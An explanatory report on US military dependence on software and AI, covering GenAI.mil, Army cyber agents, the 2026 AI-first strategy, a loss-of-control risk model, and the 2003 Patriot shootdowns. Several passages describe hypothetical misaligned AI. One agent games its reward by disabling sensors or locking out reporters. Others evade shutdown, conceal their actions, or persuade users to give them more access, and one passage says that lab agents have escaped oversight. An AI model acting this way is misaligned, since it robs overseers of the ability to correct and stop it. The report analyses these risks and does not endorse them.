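# US Military Reliance on Computers and AI, and the Risk of AI Turning Against People

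## Military reliance on AI and what it means for AI to turn against people

The United States armed forces rely on software for much of their work, including steering missiles, tracking spare parts, sorting intelligence and transmitting orders. A growing share of this software is artificial intelligence (AI), which learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In January 2026, the head of the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also used the title Department of War since September 2025) issued a strategy to speed up AI adoption, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Some AI safety researchers worry that an AI system with military capabilities could harm people its operators never meant to harm, and that a force dependent on the system might find it hard to stop it.

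### Software, models and agents

"AI" covers very different kinds of software, and the danger depends on the kind. Ordinary software follows instructions that its programmers wrote. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) counts fire-and-forget missiles among weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. In an older missile of this type, the guidance program computes the turns that bring the missile to its target. When such a program fails, an engineer can usually find the faulty line of code.

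Developers train narrow AI on examples of a single task, and no single line of code explains its output. The Army's Panoptic Junction, for instance, monitors Army networks for malicious activity. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, puts its success rate at roughly 90%, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. That figure doesn't count false alarms, which matter just as much to the operator who has to act on an alert. Narrow AI can be badly wrong, but only in a few ways. A network monitor, for example, can miss an intruder or flag an innocent user.

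A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A single model can draft memos, write code and summarise intelligence reports. The Pentagon offers several frontier models through a portal named GenAI.mil, which had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the portal at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

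Such a model becomes an AI agent when it is given software tools and carries out a task over many steps. Army Cyber Command began building agents in April 2026 for jobs such as exploitation analyst and data engineer, and has since mapped out a Cyber Protection Team made up of them. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that a person checks all of their work for now, but that the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, intends to let them do more alone as they prove reliable. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can make a mistake that changes a file, an account or a firewall before any person acts on its output.

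These categories overlap because programmers now write some ordinary software with AI help. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a Pentagon instruction in force since September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified input and requires people to review it wherever it affects safety or security. US officials have also started to say "super intelligence" where they used to say "AI", regardless of how capable the system is.

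### Who decides, and what happens at the off switch

Military planners call the steps of an attack the kill chain: find a possible target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon and decide to strike, carry out the strike, and assess the result. Militaries can use AI at any step. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends options while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person.

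Human control over weapons is usually described in terms of a loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes a weapon with a human "in the loop" as one that attacks only what a person has selected. A weapon with a human "on the loop" picks its own targets while operators watch and can halt it, and one with the human "out of the loop" needs nobody after activation. The boundaries are not fully settled. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also includes weapons with a human "on the loop", and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on the term. A fire-and-forget missile counts as "in the loop" even if no one can call it back after launch. Outside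 weapons, "in the loop" usually has the stricter meaning that a person must approve each action, and the later sections use it that way.

How well either arrangement works depends on the person in it. Someone on the loop needs enough time to intervene, while someone in the loop has to be willing to refuse sometimes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes refusal less likely.

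Using a system is also different from depending on it. A unit depends on a system if it can't do the job when the system is switched off. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, described an agent that cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15 after his team built it alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. In the first week with such an agent, the soldiers could still go back to the 100-hour method if it were turned off. But if their commander fills the 85 spare hours with other duties, and the people who knew the manual method move to other posts, the unit loses its fallback, meaning its way of doing the task without the AI. Units let fallbacks go because keeping them takes people and practice that look idle on most days. GenAI.mil's count of 1.7 million users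 therefore measures how widely the models are used, but is little help in judging how many offices could manage without them.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a headquarters that cannot move fuel because its planning software is down has lost some control. Most of the literature uses "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. From here on, the term has that narrower meaning. Dependence links the two senses, because a commander who cannot work without a system will hesitate to stop it.

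### Four ways to harm the wrong people

A military AI system turns against people when it harms people whom the responsible commanders, acting lawfully, did not mean to harm. Harm alone is not enough, because armed forces build some systems to hurt people. A system can turn against people in four ways.

The most common problem is error, where the system or the person using it does the intended job badly. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons listed human error, malfunctions, degraded communications and coding errors among the causes of failure, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. AI can also fail in stranger ways. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recalls that users of early GPT models asked about a very rare string of letters and got an explanation of the word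 "distribute". Test and evaluation, which checks whether a system works as required before and after it is fielded, exists largely to catch errors.

An enemy may also capture a system by breaking into it, tampering with its parts or feeding it false data. The software may then run flawlessly for the enemy. Misuse occurs when someone on the system's own side, with real access, gives an order they have no right to give and the system carries it out. Making software follow orders more reliably does nothing to prevent misuse and may make it easier.

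An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that differ from those its developers and operators intended. An "aim" here is a result that the system's behaviour consistently works toward, and the word doesn't imply hatred or awareness. For example, an agent rewarded in training for closing security alerts may learn to close them by fixing the faults, disabling the sensors, or locking out the people who file the reports.

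A miscalibrated sensor stays miscalibrated in the same way while engineers look for the fault. But an AI system can achieve almost any aim more easily if it keeps running, so a capable misaligned system may work around the people who try to fix it or shut it down. A later section examines the evidence on how far existing models do this. The Vanguard USA notes in its report on the Army's agents that agents from leading AI laboratories have already escaped oversight and broken into outside organisations.

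What follows is mainly about misalignment, and the other three matter chiefly as evidence about it. Past errors show how readily people trust a wrong output. Intrusions show what a misaligned agent in the same position could reach, and cases of misuse show whether people nearby notice or refuse. The four also overlap, because hostile inputs, including those from insiders, can cause misalignment or malfunction, as Stix and colleagues point out.

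Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control events by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" does some damage and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Their example is an AI system that escalates a military conflict into mutual bombing. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects everyone, as human extinction would. Most of the concrete scenarios they found in the literature are bounded. They also warn that defence documents already use "loss of control" for other things, such as an adversary seizing a weapon, leaked information or a near miss in air combat, so officials may misunderstand the phrase.

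### The risk as a product

For a misaligned military system to harm people, several things have to go wrong together, and it helps to write them as a product:

*risk = chance that a misaligned system is deployed or gains entry × chance that it has means × chance that nobody stops it × harm*

"Means" covers anything an AI system can act through: weapons, networks, data, money, or the decisions of people who trust it. Each chance applies only if the earlier conditions hold.

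Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, arrive at nearly the same three chances by asking whether wars other than those between great powers, such as civil wars and proxy wars, make loss of control more dangerous. They hypothesize that such wars speed up the deployment of misaligned systems, lead people to give those systems risky affordances (access to sensitive information, the power to issue commands, freedom from human approval), and make failures harder to detect and contain.

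They raise a doubt about each. Haste matters only if making a system safer reduces speed or capability, and war could equally make commanders wary of machines they cannot predict. Wider affordances are dangerous where AI replaces human judgment, but AI that helps people supervise could lower the risk. Detection can fail because nobody sees the problem, nobody can trace it to the AI, or nobody has the access and authority to shut the system down. Better satellite imagery and monitoring would help with at least the first of these.

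Only some of this applies to US forces. Everything Kempkey and colleagues describe depends on the warring parties obtaining highly capable AI, and the Pentagon already has frontier models. But the Pentagon also has clear authority over its own networks, which a militia or a collapsing government may lack. The mechanism that applies best to US forces is lock-in, where an early decision to deploy a system becomes harder to reverse once people have built their work around it.

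*The Loss of Control Playbook* is more useful on the second factor because it separates affordances from permissions, which Kempkey and colleagues treat as one. An affordance is a resource or opportunity for acting on the world, such as a connection to a mail server. A permission is an authorisation to use it in a given way, such as to read messages but not send them. Both sit within a deployment context, which is the task and its setting. An AI system that only transliterates old documents in a military archive poses a different risk from one inside a targeting system, even though both serve the same armed force. Stix and colleagues advise decision-makers to withhold every affordance the task does not need, cut permissions to the minimum, and reject some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefit.

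This advice is attractive because an armed force can follow it now, without first determining which models are misaligned. But Stix and colleagues concede that every restriction also makes the system less useful. Eubank asked about his agents, "How do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?"

The playbook also makes the stronger claim that once a sufficiently capable system has enough access to cause loss of control, misalignment or a malfunction will very probably trigger it eventually, because nobody can rule out malfunctions over the system's whole life. This claim is weaker than it sounds because it doesn't include a yearly rate, which planners need. Any constant yearly chance approaches certainty over enough time. For example, a hypothetical 1% a year comes to about 10% over ten years and 95% over three hundred.

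Nobody has a good figure for the rate. Kempkey and colleagues multiply factors when discussing terrorism and great-power war, but not loss of control, because the result would be falsely precise. The numbers below are therefore invented, only to show how the product changes with its factors.

| | Misaligned system is in place | It has means | Nobody stops it | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light reliance | 1% | 10% | 20% | 0.02% |
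| Heavy reliance | 1% | 50% | 40% | 0.2% |

The model is the same in both rows and equally likely to be misaligned. The risk is ten times as large because the armed force has connected the model to more systems, which multiplies the second factor by five, and has let its fallbacks lapse, which doubles the third. If an incident would kill 1,000 people, the expected toll rises from 0.2 deaths to 2, though the actual toll would almost always be zero.

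In practice, the factors would affect one another. Deadline pressure can weaken testing, widen access and reduce supervision at the same time. Misalignment itself can raise the third factor. If the 40% comes from experience with ordinary faults, the right figure for a misaligned system that conceals what it does might be 80%, which would double the product to 0.4%. A future system might also persuade poorly informed users to give it more access, a possibility that Stix and colleagues take seriously. An increase in one factor can also lower another. Army Cyber Command's operators check their agents' work daily, so closer use may expose a bad system sooner than occasional use would.

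The product also doesn't show how many copies are running. Suppose a hundred units each rely on an unrelated AI system, and each system has a 1% chance of being misaligned, a figure chosen only for illustration. There is then about a 63% chance that at least one is misaligned, but the others are probably sound and can take over its work. If all hundred units run the same model, the chance of any misalignment falls to 1%, but if it occurs, every copy is misaligned at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables or misdirects many systems because they share a component. The average number of misaligned systems is one in both cases, but when a shared model is misaligned, no sound system is left to take over.

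## How computers and AI spread through the US armed forces

The armed forces depended on computers long before they had AI. In the 1950s the Air Force built SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a network of air-defence centres meant to stop Soviet bombers. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to a centre, where a computer that filled a whole floor combined them into tracks on operators' screens. An operator pointed a light gun at a suspicious track, and the computer calculated the course a fighter should fly to intercept it. People still chose what to attack, but they relied on the computer because they could not have combined the radar readings in time themselves. SAGE ran from 1958 into the early 1980s.

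Each centre kept a second computer ready in case the first broke down. The second computer protected the centre against a burnt-out vacuum tube, but not against a mistake in the program, because both computers ran the same program.

Software then spread into military aircraft. By one widely repeated tally, it performed about 8% of the F-4 fighter's functions in 1960, 45% of the F-16's in 1982 and 80% of the F-22's in 2000. The tally is rough because engineers have no standard way to count "functions". It also gives equal weight to keeping an F-22 stable in the air and tuning its radio.

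The F-35 continues the trend. Mission software controls its radar so that the radar can also carry out electronic warfare, as Aviation Today (2003) reported during development. Other programs combine readings from the aircraft's own sensors with data from nearby F-35s. *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification*, a paper on the maker's website, describes how hard it was to ensure that every track on the display was real and that no aircraft appeared twice. Engineers were still working on this problem in the last software versions of the development phase. Like a SAGE operator, an F-35 pilot has few ways to check a track that is too far away to see. The software also keeps changing after delivery. Most of the more than 80 upgrades in the F-35's Block 4 package are software, according to the Mitchell Institute's *Accelerating Fifth Generation Airpower* (2023).

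Meanwhile, the Pentagon lost its influence over the companies that made its electronics. The National Academies noted in a study of avionics that since 1995 the military has accounted for less than 1% of the commercial chip market. The military has therefore had to rely more and more on off-the-shelf parts.

AI has followed the same route. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, established Project Maven in April 2017 to bring AI into the military, and the Pentagon set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018. Generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, spread later. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that roughly 80,000 people in the department used it when the second Trump administration began (quoted in Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Many of them used models that military laboratories had put together. Most now use models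 that Google, OpenAI and xAI develop mainly for civilian customers.

### What each branch would lose

In each branch, software now does some work that people could take over only slowly, or not at all. The table gives one example for each.

| Branch | Work that needs software | AI in use | What remains if the software fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Calculating how to aim artillery | GenAI.mil, a chatbot for recruiters, an agent for a cyber workflow | Charts and printed firing tables, which are slower |
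| Navy | Linking a ship's radar to its air-defence missiles | GenAI.mil | Short-range guns with their own radar and software |
| Air Force | Flying the F-35 and fusing its sensor data | GenAI.mil | Spare flight computers, and older aircraft |
| Marine Corps | Linking radar, command system and interceptors | GenAI.mil | Shoulder-fired missiles with a much shorter range |
| Space Force | Correcting the clock and orbit data that GPS satellites broadcast | GenAI.mil | A second control station, and navigation aids that don't need GPS |
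| Cyber Command | Watching military networks for intruders | Agents at its Army component, with people checking their work | Analysts reading logs by hand |

The branches also use or test other AI, much of it in drones and in targeting software such as the Maven Smart System, which later sections cover.

A failure in one program can idle equipment that still works. In June 2026 the Marine Corps announced that its Medium-Range Intercept Capability had joined Marine forces in the Indo-Pacific, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. The system combines an American radar and command system with control software and interceptor missiles from Israel's Iron Dome. If the command software fails, the radar can still detect an incoming missile and the interceptors are still in their launchers, but the crew has no quick way to connect the two.

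Some of the fallbacks in the table might fail for the same reason as the main system. A spare flight computer or a second GPS control station may fail along with the first if both run the same faulty program, as the paired SAGE computers would have done. A printed firing table, however, works whatever has gone wrong with the artillery computer. Public records also reveal little about how often units practise the manual methods, and an unpractised fallback may be too slow to be useful in combat.

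All the branches use satellite navigation. A GPS receiver finds its position by timing signals from several satellites, so a small error in a satellite's clock causes an error in the receiver's position. Computers at the control station calculate corrections and send them to the satellites. Without those updates, the system would lose accuracy gradually, which gives operators time to respond, whereas enemy jamming can cut off a receiver at once. As a safeguard, the Pentagon awarded $43 million in July 2026 for "assured" positioning, navigation and timing devices for the Army, according to *Pentagon Makes Final FY26 Selections Under APFIT Program* (Edwards, 2026).

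Military logistics involves too many transactions to return to paper. The Defense Logistics Agency supports $55 billion to $60 billion of supply-chain activity a year and handles about 13 billion transactions, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). The agency wants to use predictive analytics to spot shortages early, but it is still cleaning up the data. Adarryl Roberts, its chief information officer, said that some weapon parts take between two and five years to buy, produce and deliver. With lead times that long, if a model wrongly predicted that the Air Force needed fewer of a certain part, maintenance crews might not notice for years, and a corrected order could take years more to arrive.

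Maintenance and supply records can also reveal more together than they do separately. MeriTalk reported a hypothetical case from Garrett Lee, who sells security products to government for Broadcom. An AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans could work out which units would struggle over the next 60 days, even if that information wasn't in any document. Lee was worried about leaks, but the same access would also let a misaligned agent identify the armed forces' weak points without breaking into anything.

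A single fault could reach the most people through office software. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed a $9.7 billion deal with Dell that covers Microsoft 365 and cloud subscriptions across the services. MeriTalk's *DOD CIO Signals More Enterprise Tech Deals Following $9.7B Dell Agreement* reports an expected saving of $422 million a year. Buying the same tools for everyone also makes it easier to share files, but one bad update could disrupt every service at once.

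Pentagon staff also use AI to draft the reports that Congress requires. Fortune (2026) reports that, by one official's account, they finish these reports far faster than before. The speed is attractive because Congress required about 1,400 reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. But members of Congress use these reports to oversee the department, and errors in the AI's drafts could mislead them if staff check those drafts less carefully than they once researched their own.

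### The January 2026 strategy

Much of this growth happened as each office bought what it needed. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made it department-wide policy on 9 January 2026. In a memorandum to senior leaders and commanders, he ordered the department to become an "AI-first" warfighting force "across all components, from front to back" (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth explained that "AI-first" requires more than adding AI to existing workflows. Staff must imagine how they would have designed each workflow if today's AI had existed at the time, and then rebuild it that way. An office that adds a model to an old procedure can usually fall back on that procedure, at least for a while, but a procedure designed around a model from the start may never have had a manual version.

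Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are meant to lead the way.

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology firms find, test and scale up new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster development of AI-enabled simulations |
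| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replacing "static" deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Office work | Frontier models for three million staff, at all classification levels |
| Enterprise Agents | Office work | A playbook for building and deploying office agents quickly and securely |

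Each project has one accountable leader, who must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth gave the projects six months to hold a first demonstration with the people who would use the result. He also gave every military department, combatant command and agency 30 days to name at least three projects to follow them. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which coordinates AI across the Pentagon, ranks these later projects by "speed and impact".

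Several other orders in the memorandum bear on the risk more directly than the projects do. Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. Frequent updates can fix known faults, but they may also replace a model soon after a unit has tested its agents on it, and the new model may behave differently in cases the unit did not test.

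A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't written into law. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes rules on data sharing, contracting, hiring, test and evaluation, and certification, as well as the "authority to operate", the formal approval a system needs before it runs on a military network. In a speech at SpaceX that month, he said the Pentagon would treat such barriers as "operational risks", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. As the memorandum is worded, the board could waive many of the department's own safeguards, because they exist only as policy, but not tests that Congress requires.

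Automation is speeding up some of the same approvals. MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews* reports that the Army's Project Gatekeeper, which opened on 23 October 2026, scans commercial software for vulnerabilities and drafts the compliance paperwork. The Army says it can cut reviews from months to minutes, though Army officials still make the final decision. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is testing AI agents on parts of the approval process elsewhere. An automated scan may well catch known flaws more reliably than a tired reviewer, but the military would then be relying on software to help decide which software to approve, and the scanner would miss the same kinds of flaws in every product it checked.

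Hegseth also ordered a budget review of exercises that "do not meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities". Some of these exercises may be out of date, but others may be a headquarters' only chance that year to practise working without its software. A commander could practise both ways of working by starting an exercise with AI and switching it off halfway through, but the memorandum does not ask for this. The CDAO must also measure how much people use each system and how it affects the mission. Those measures will be the main basis for future funding, and a manager who keeps a manual process running will have little use to report.

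Hegseth ordered programme managers to insist on modular designs, with interfaces open enough for an outside company to replace a component without the original contractor's help. If the Pentagon enforces this order, a unit could more easily withdraw a faulty model and use another vendor's, though it would need to have already tested the replacement on the same task.

In the memorandum's most quoted sentence, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment". If he meant the alignment of AI systems, he accepted a greater chance of deploying misaligned ones in return for faster adoption. But the sentence comes in a passage about learning speed and adoption rates, so he may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. That reading is less alarming, though offices that don't wait for one another may also skip each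 other's safety checks. He also did not say how imperfect alignment, in either sense, could be before the risk became unacceptable.

### GenAI.mil, the widest channel

GenAI.mil has spread faster than anything else in the strategy. Hegseth launched the portal in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. The Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force have adopted it as their preferred AI system for general work, according to Harper. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) reported in February that the portal had passed one million users in two months.

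On 22 September, Mazol said that 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used the portal. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher figure for one week alone. Mazol was probably repeating an older count, since another official had given the same 1.7 million at the end of June. By either count, more than half of the department's personnel have used it.

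Mazol's figure for daily use is more useful for judging dependence. About 500,000 people, a sixth of the workforce, seem to use generative AI "pretty much every day", and they are the most likely to have changed how they work. Someone who has used the portal once to polish a memo would be little affected if it disappeared.

Early users gave the portal mixed reviews. Some praised it for writing memos, slides and award packages, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, while others doubted it could do much more. One defence official called it "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". If the sceptics were right about its usefulness, losing the portal would do little harm, but the official's complaint about lock-in suggests the harm could be greater.

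The portal also lets ordinary staff build agents, and by April 2026 they had built about 100,000. Many of these may be abandoned experiments, and an agent that formats travel claims is harmless in most circumstances. But if ChatGPT and Grok arrived only in August, as Harper reports, most of the agents built by April probably ran on Gemini. A fault in the Gemini models could therefore have affected tens of thousands of agents in every service at once. Adding ChatGPT and Grok reduces this reliance on Gemini only if staff spread their work across the models.

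So far most of this work is unclassified. Mazol said the Pentagon would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks and to special access programmes, which hold its most closely guarded projects. Through other channels, the Pentagon has already authorised frontier AI vendors for its highest-classification networks, and on 1 May it raised their number from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Having more vendors could reduce reliance on any single model, but it also gives more models access to sensitive work, and each needs its own testing.

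A shortage of computing power may slow the spread of AI. "AI is getting put into everything," said Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO. "That scares me, mainly because of capacity." He wants offices to use smaller models where they are good enough. That would save money and might also lower risk, since narrow models can go wrong in fewer ways. A shortage would be more dangerous in a war, when every headquarters would want more computing at the same time and some would have to work without it at short notice.

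### What is running and what is only announced

Official statements tend to describe plans as confidently as working systems. The Army's Project Griffin, for example, is a $2.6 million pilot to develop an autonomous, agent-based platform for defending Army networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. The Army chose AWS and WWT for the pilot in October 2026, so nobody yet depends on it. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that in December the Pentagon was still organising the command, which Hegseth had proposed that autumn.

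The progress of the Pace-Setting Projects is harder to judge. Their six-month deadline fell on 9 July 2026, and Kane and Chaudhry write that the department missed it. Their claim that the department also said nothing about the projects' status is too strong. On 25 June the Pentagon announced Agent Network as a system that scans intelligence and gives commanders options within seconds (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). A Swarm Forge demonstration was scheduled for 22 to 26 June at Camp Blanding in Florida, with 25 companies chosen from 133 submissions (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). GenAI.mil already had more than a million users.

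The first half of the claim is more plausible. The Pentagon unveiled Agent Network before its testing and operational evaluation, so the announcement does not count as a demonstration. The department has not publicly confirmed that it missed the deadline, nor has it shown that all seven projects met it. The safest reading is that GenAI.mil is in daily use, Swarm Forge has reached field trials, Agent Network exists but was untested in June, and there is little public evidence of results from the other four.

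Ordinary security work has also slowed the arrival of new models, despite the 30-day target. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT was coming to the portal. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that it went live on 31 August, 203 days later, after months of security testing. Hegseth had promised Grok by the end of January. MeriTalk listed it as already on the portal in February, but Harper dates its arrival to August. These delays show that some checks held even after the Secretary of Defense had come out strongly against delay. They don't prove that the target is out of reach, because a vendor's first approval takes longer than an update to a product already in use.

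The military fields new weapons far more slowly than chatbots. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that major weapon programmes are now expected to take more than 12 years to deliver a first capability. A 30-day AI model update does not shorten the time it takes to build a ship. Reliance on AI is therefore likely to grow fastest where the Pentagon can add it to equipment and networks it already owns, including in most offices and headquarters.

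Beyond the seven projects, the Pentagon is building more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The figure may leave some out, since the GAO found that the department's AI inventory excluded classified work when it examined the list in 2022.

The staff meant to keep this growth responsible has not grown with it. In February 2026 the division in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were still unfinished by April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). With more than 300 projects, that is over 100 for each person. This ratio somewhat overstates the shortage, since each project has its own engineers and testers, but CDAO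 officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

Spending on AI is the hardest part to measure, because contracts often bundle AI with other software and some of the work is secret. The Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic a combined total of up to $800 million for custom AI systems, according to BGR. Its 18 major business IT programmes planned to spend $10.3 billion over fiscal years 2024 to 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Fraud, Cyber, Performance Gaps Across $10.3B in DOD IT Programs*, and only five of them reported using AI to help secure their systems. Most of this money is for ordinary software, so the two sums can't be added to give a total for AI. The Pentagon also plans to invest more than $2.4 trillion in its costliest weapon programmes, by the GAO's count, and a growing share of those weapons' capabilities will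 depend on software.

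## Weapons that select and attack targets on their own

A weapon that picks its own targets is the most direct means an AI system could have of harming people, because no person has to act before it kills someone. The US military has had such weapons for decades. SAGE operators chose what to attack, but later the network could also send updates straight to the weapons, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. The military later fielded systems that automated every part of an engagement. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems among weapons that can find and attack targets under defined conditions. All three defend against missiles that may arrive within seconds.

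### One engagement, step by step

A Patriot engagement begins when the radar picks up echoes from an object in the sky. Software links successive echoes into a track, which records the object's position, speed and heading. It then classifies the track by comparing it with stored profiles of aircraft and missiles. The system also sends a radio query known as IFF (identification friend or foe), and a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply with the right code.

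Next, the target rule determines whether an object of that class, in that place, may be attacked. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the next step depends on the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode, the battery holds fire until an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can abort the missile in flight in either mode.

The table gives examples of what three kinds of fault could cause at each step. The middle column applies mainly to future weapons with learned behaviour.

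| Step | Wrong classification | Wrong objective | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Interference produces a track where there is no object | The radar concentrates on easy targets and neglects the rest | New settings hide part of the sky |
| Classifying | An airliner gets the label "missile" | The software leans towards "hostile" because training penalised misses more than false alarms | Someone deletes the codes that identify friendly aircraft |
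| Applying the target rule | A sound rule permits an attack on the wrong object | The weapon protects its own launcher ahead of people nearby | The self-defence zone grows to include an air corridor |
| Releasing the weapon | The operator approves the shot, or fails to stop it, because the label looks right | The weapon fires early, before more data can settle the doubt | Semi-automatic mode becomes automatic |
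| Aborting | The operator sees the same wrong label and no reason to abort | The software delays a warning that would cost it a hit | The abort command no longer reaches the missile |

A classification error affects only the objects the software misidentifies. A wrong objective is harder to spot because it can bias every step so slightly that each looks reasonable by itself. After a rule change, the software may classify every object correctly and still attack the wrong ones, so an engineer who checks only classification accuracy would miss the problem. In all three cases, the operator can prevent the harm only with information that doesn't come from the faulty software.

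### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmitters, heading directly at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

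The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes. The Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from around the world, not only those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, referring to the missing communications links, not to automatic fire.

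The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if they had waited and the missile had been real, it could have killed them. US investigators found that the crew followed the rules and were not negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

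On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reported at the time. Hawley, an Army psychologist who later investigated both shootdowns, describes how a safeguard added after the loss of the Tornado failed. Commanders had kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that people could check again before anything fired. Then electromagnetic interference caused a radar to show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and found White's jet instead.

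In his 2007 report, Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In his later account, he wrote that the system was responding to a false track and had not misclassified the jet at all. If the later account is right, software that recognised aircraft perfectly would not have saved White. The Tornado's attackers chose to fire because they believed the label on their display, but nobody chose to fire at the F/A-18.

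The Patriots did their main job well. They fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But US batteries carried out only 11 engagements, and two of them (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

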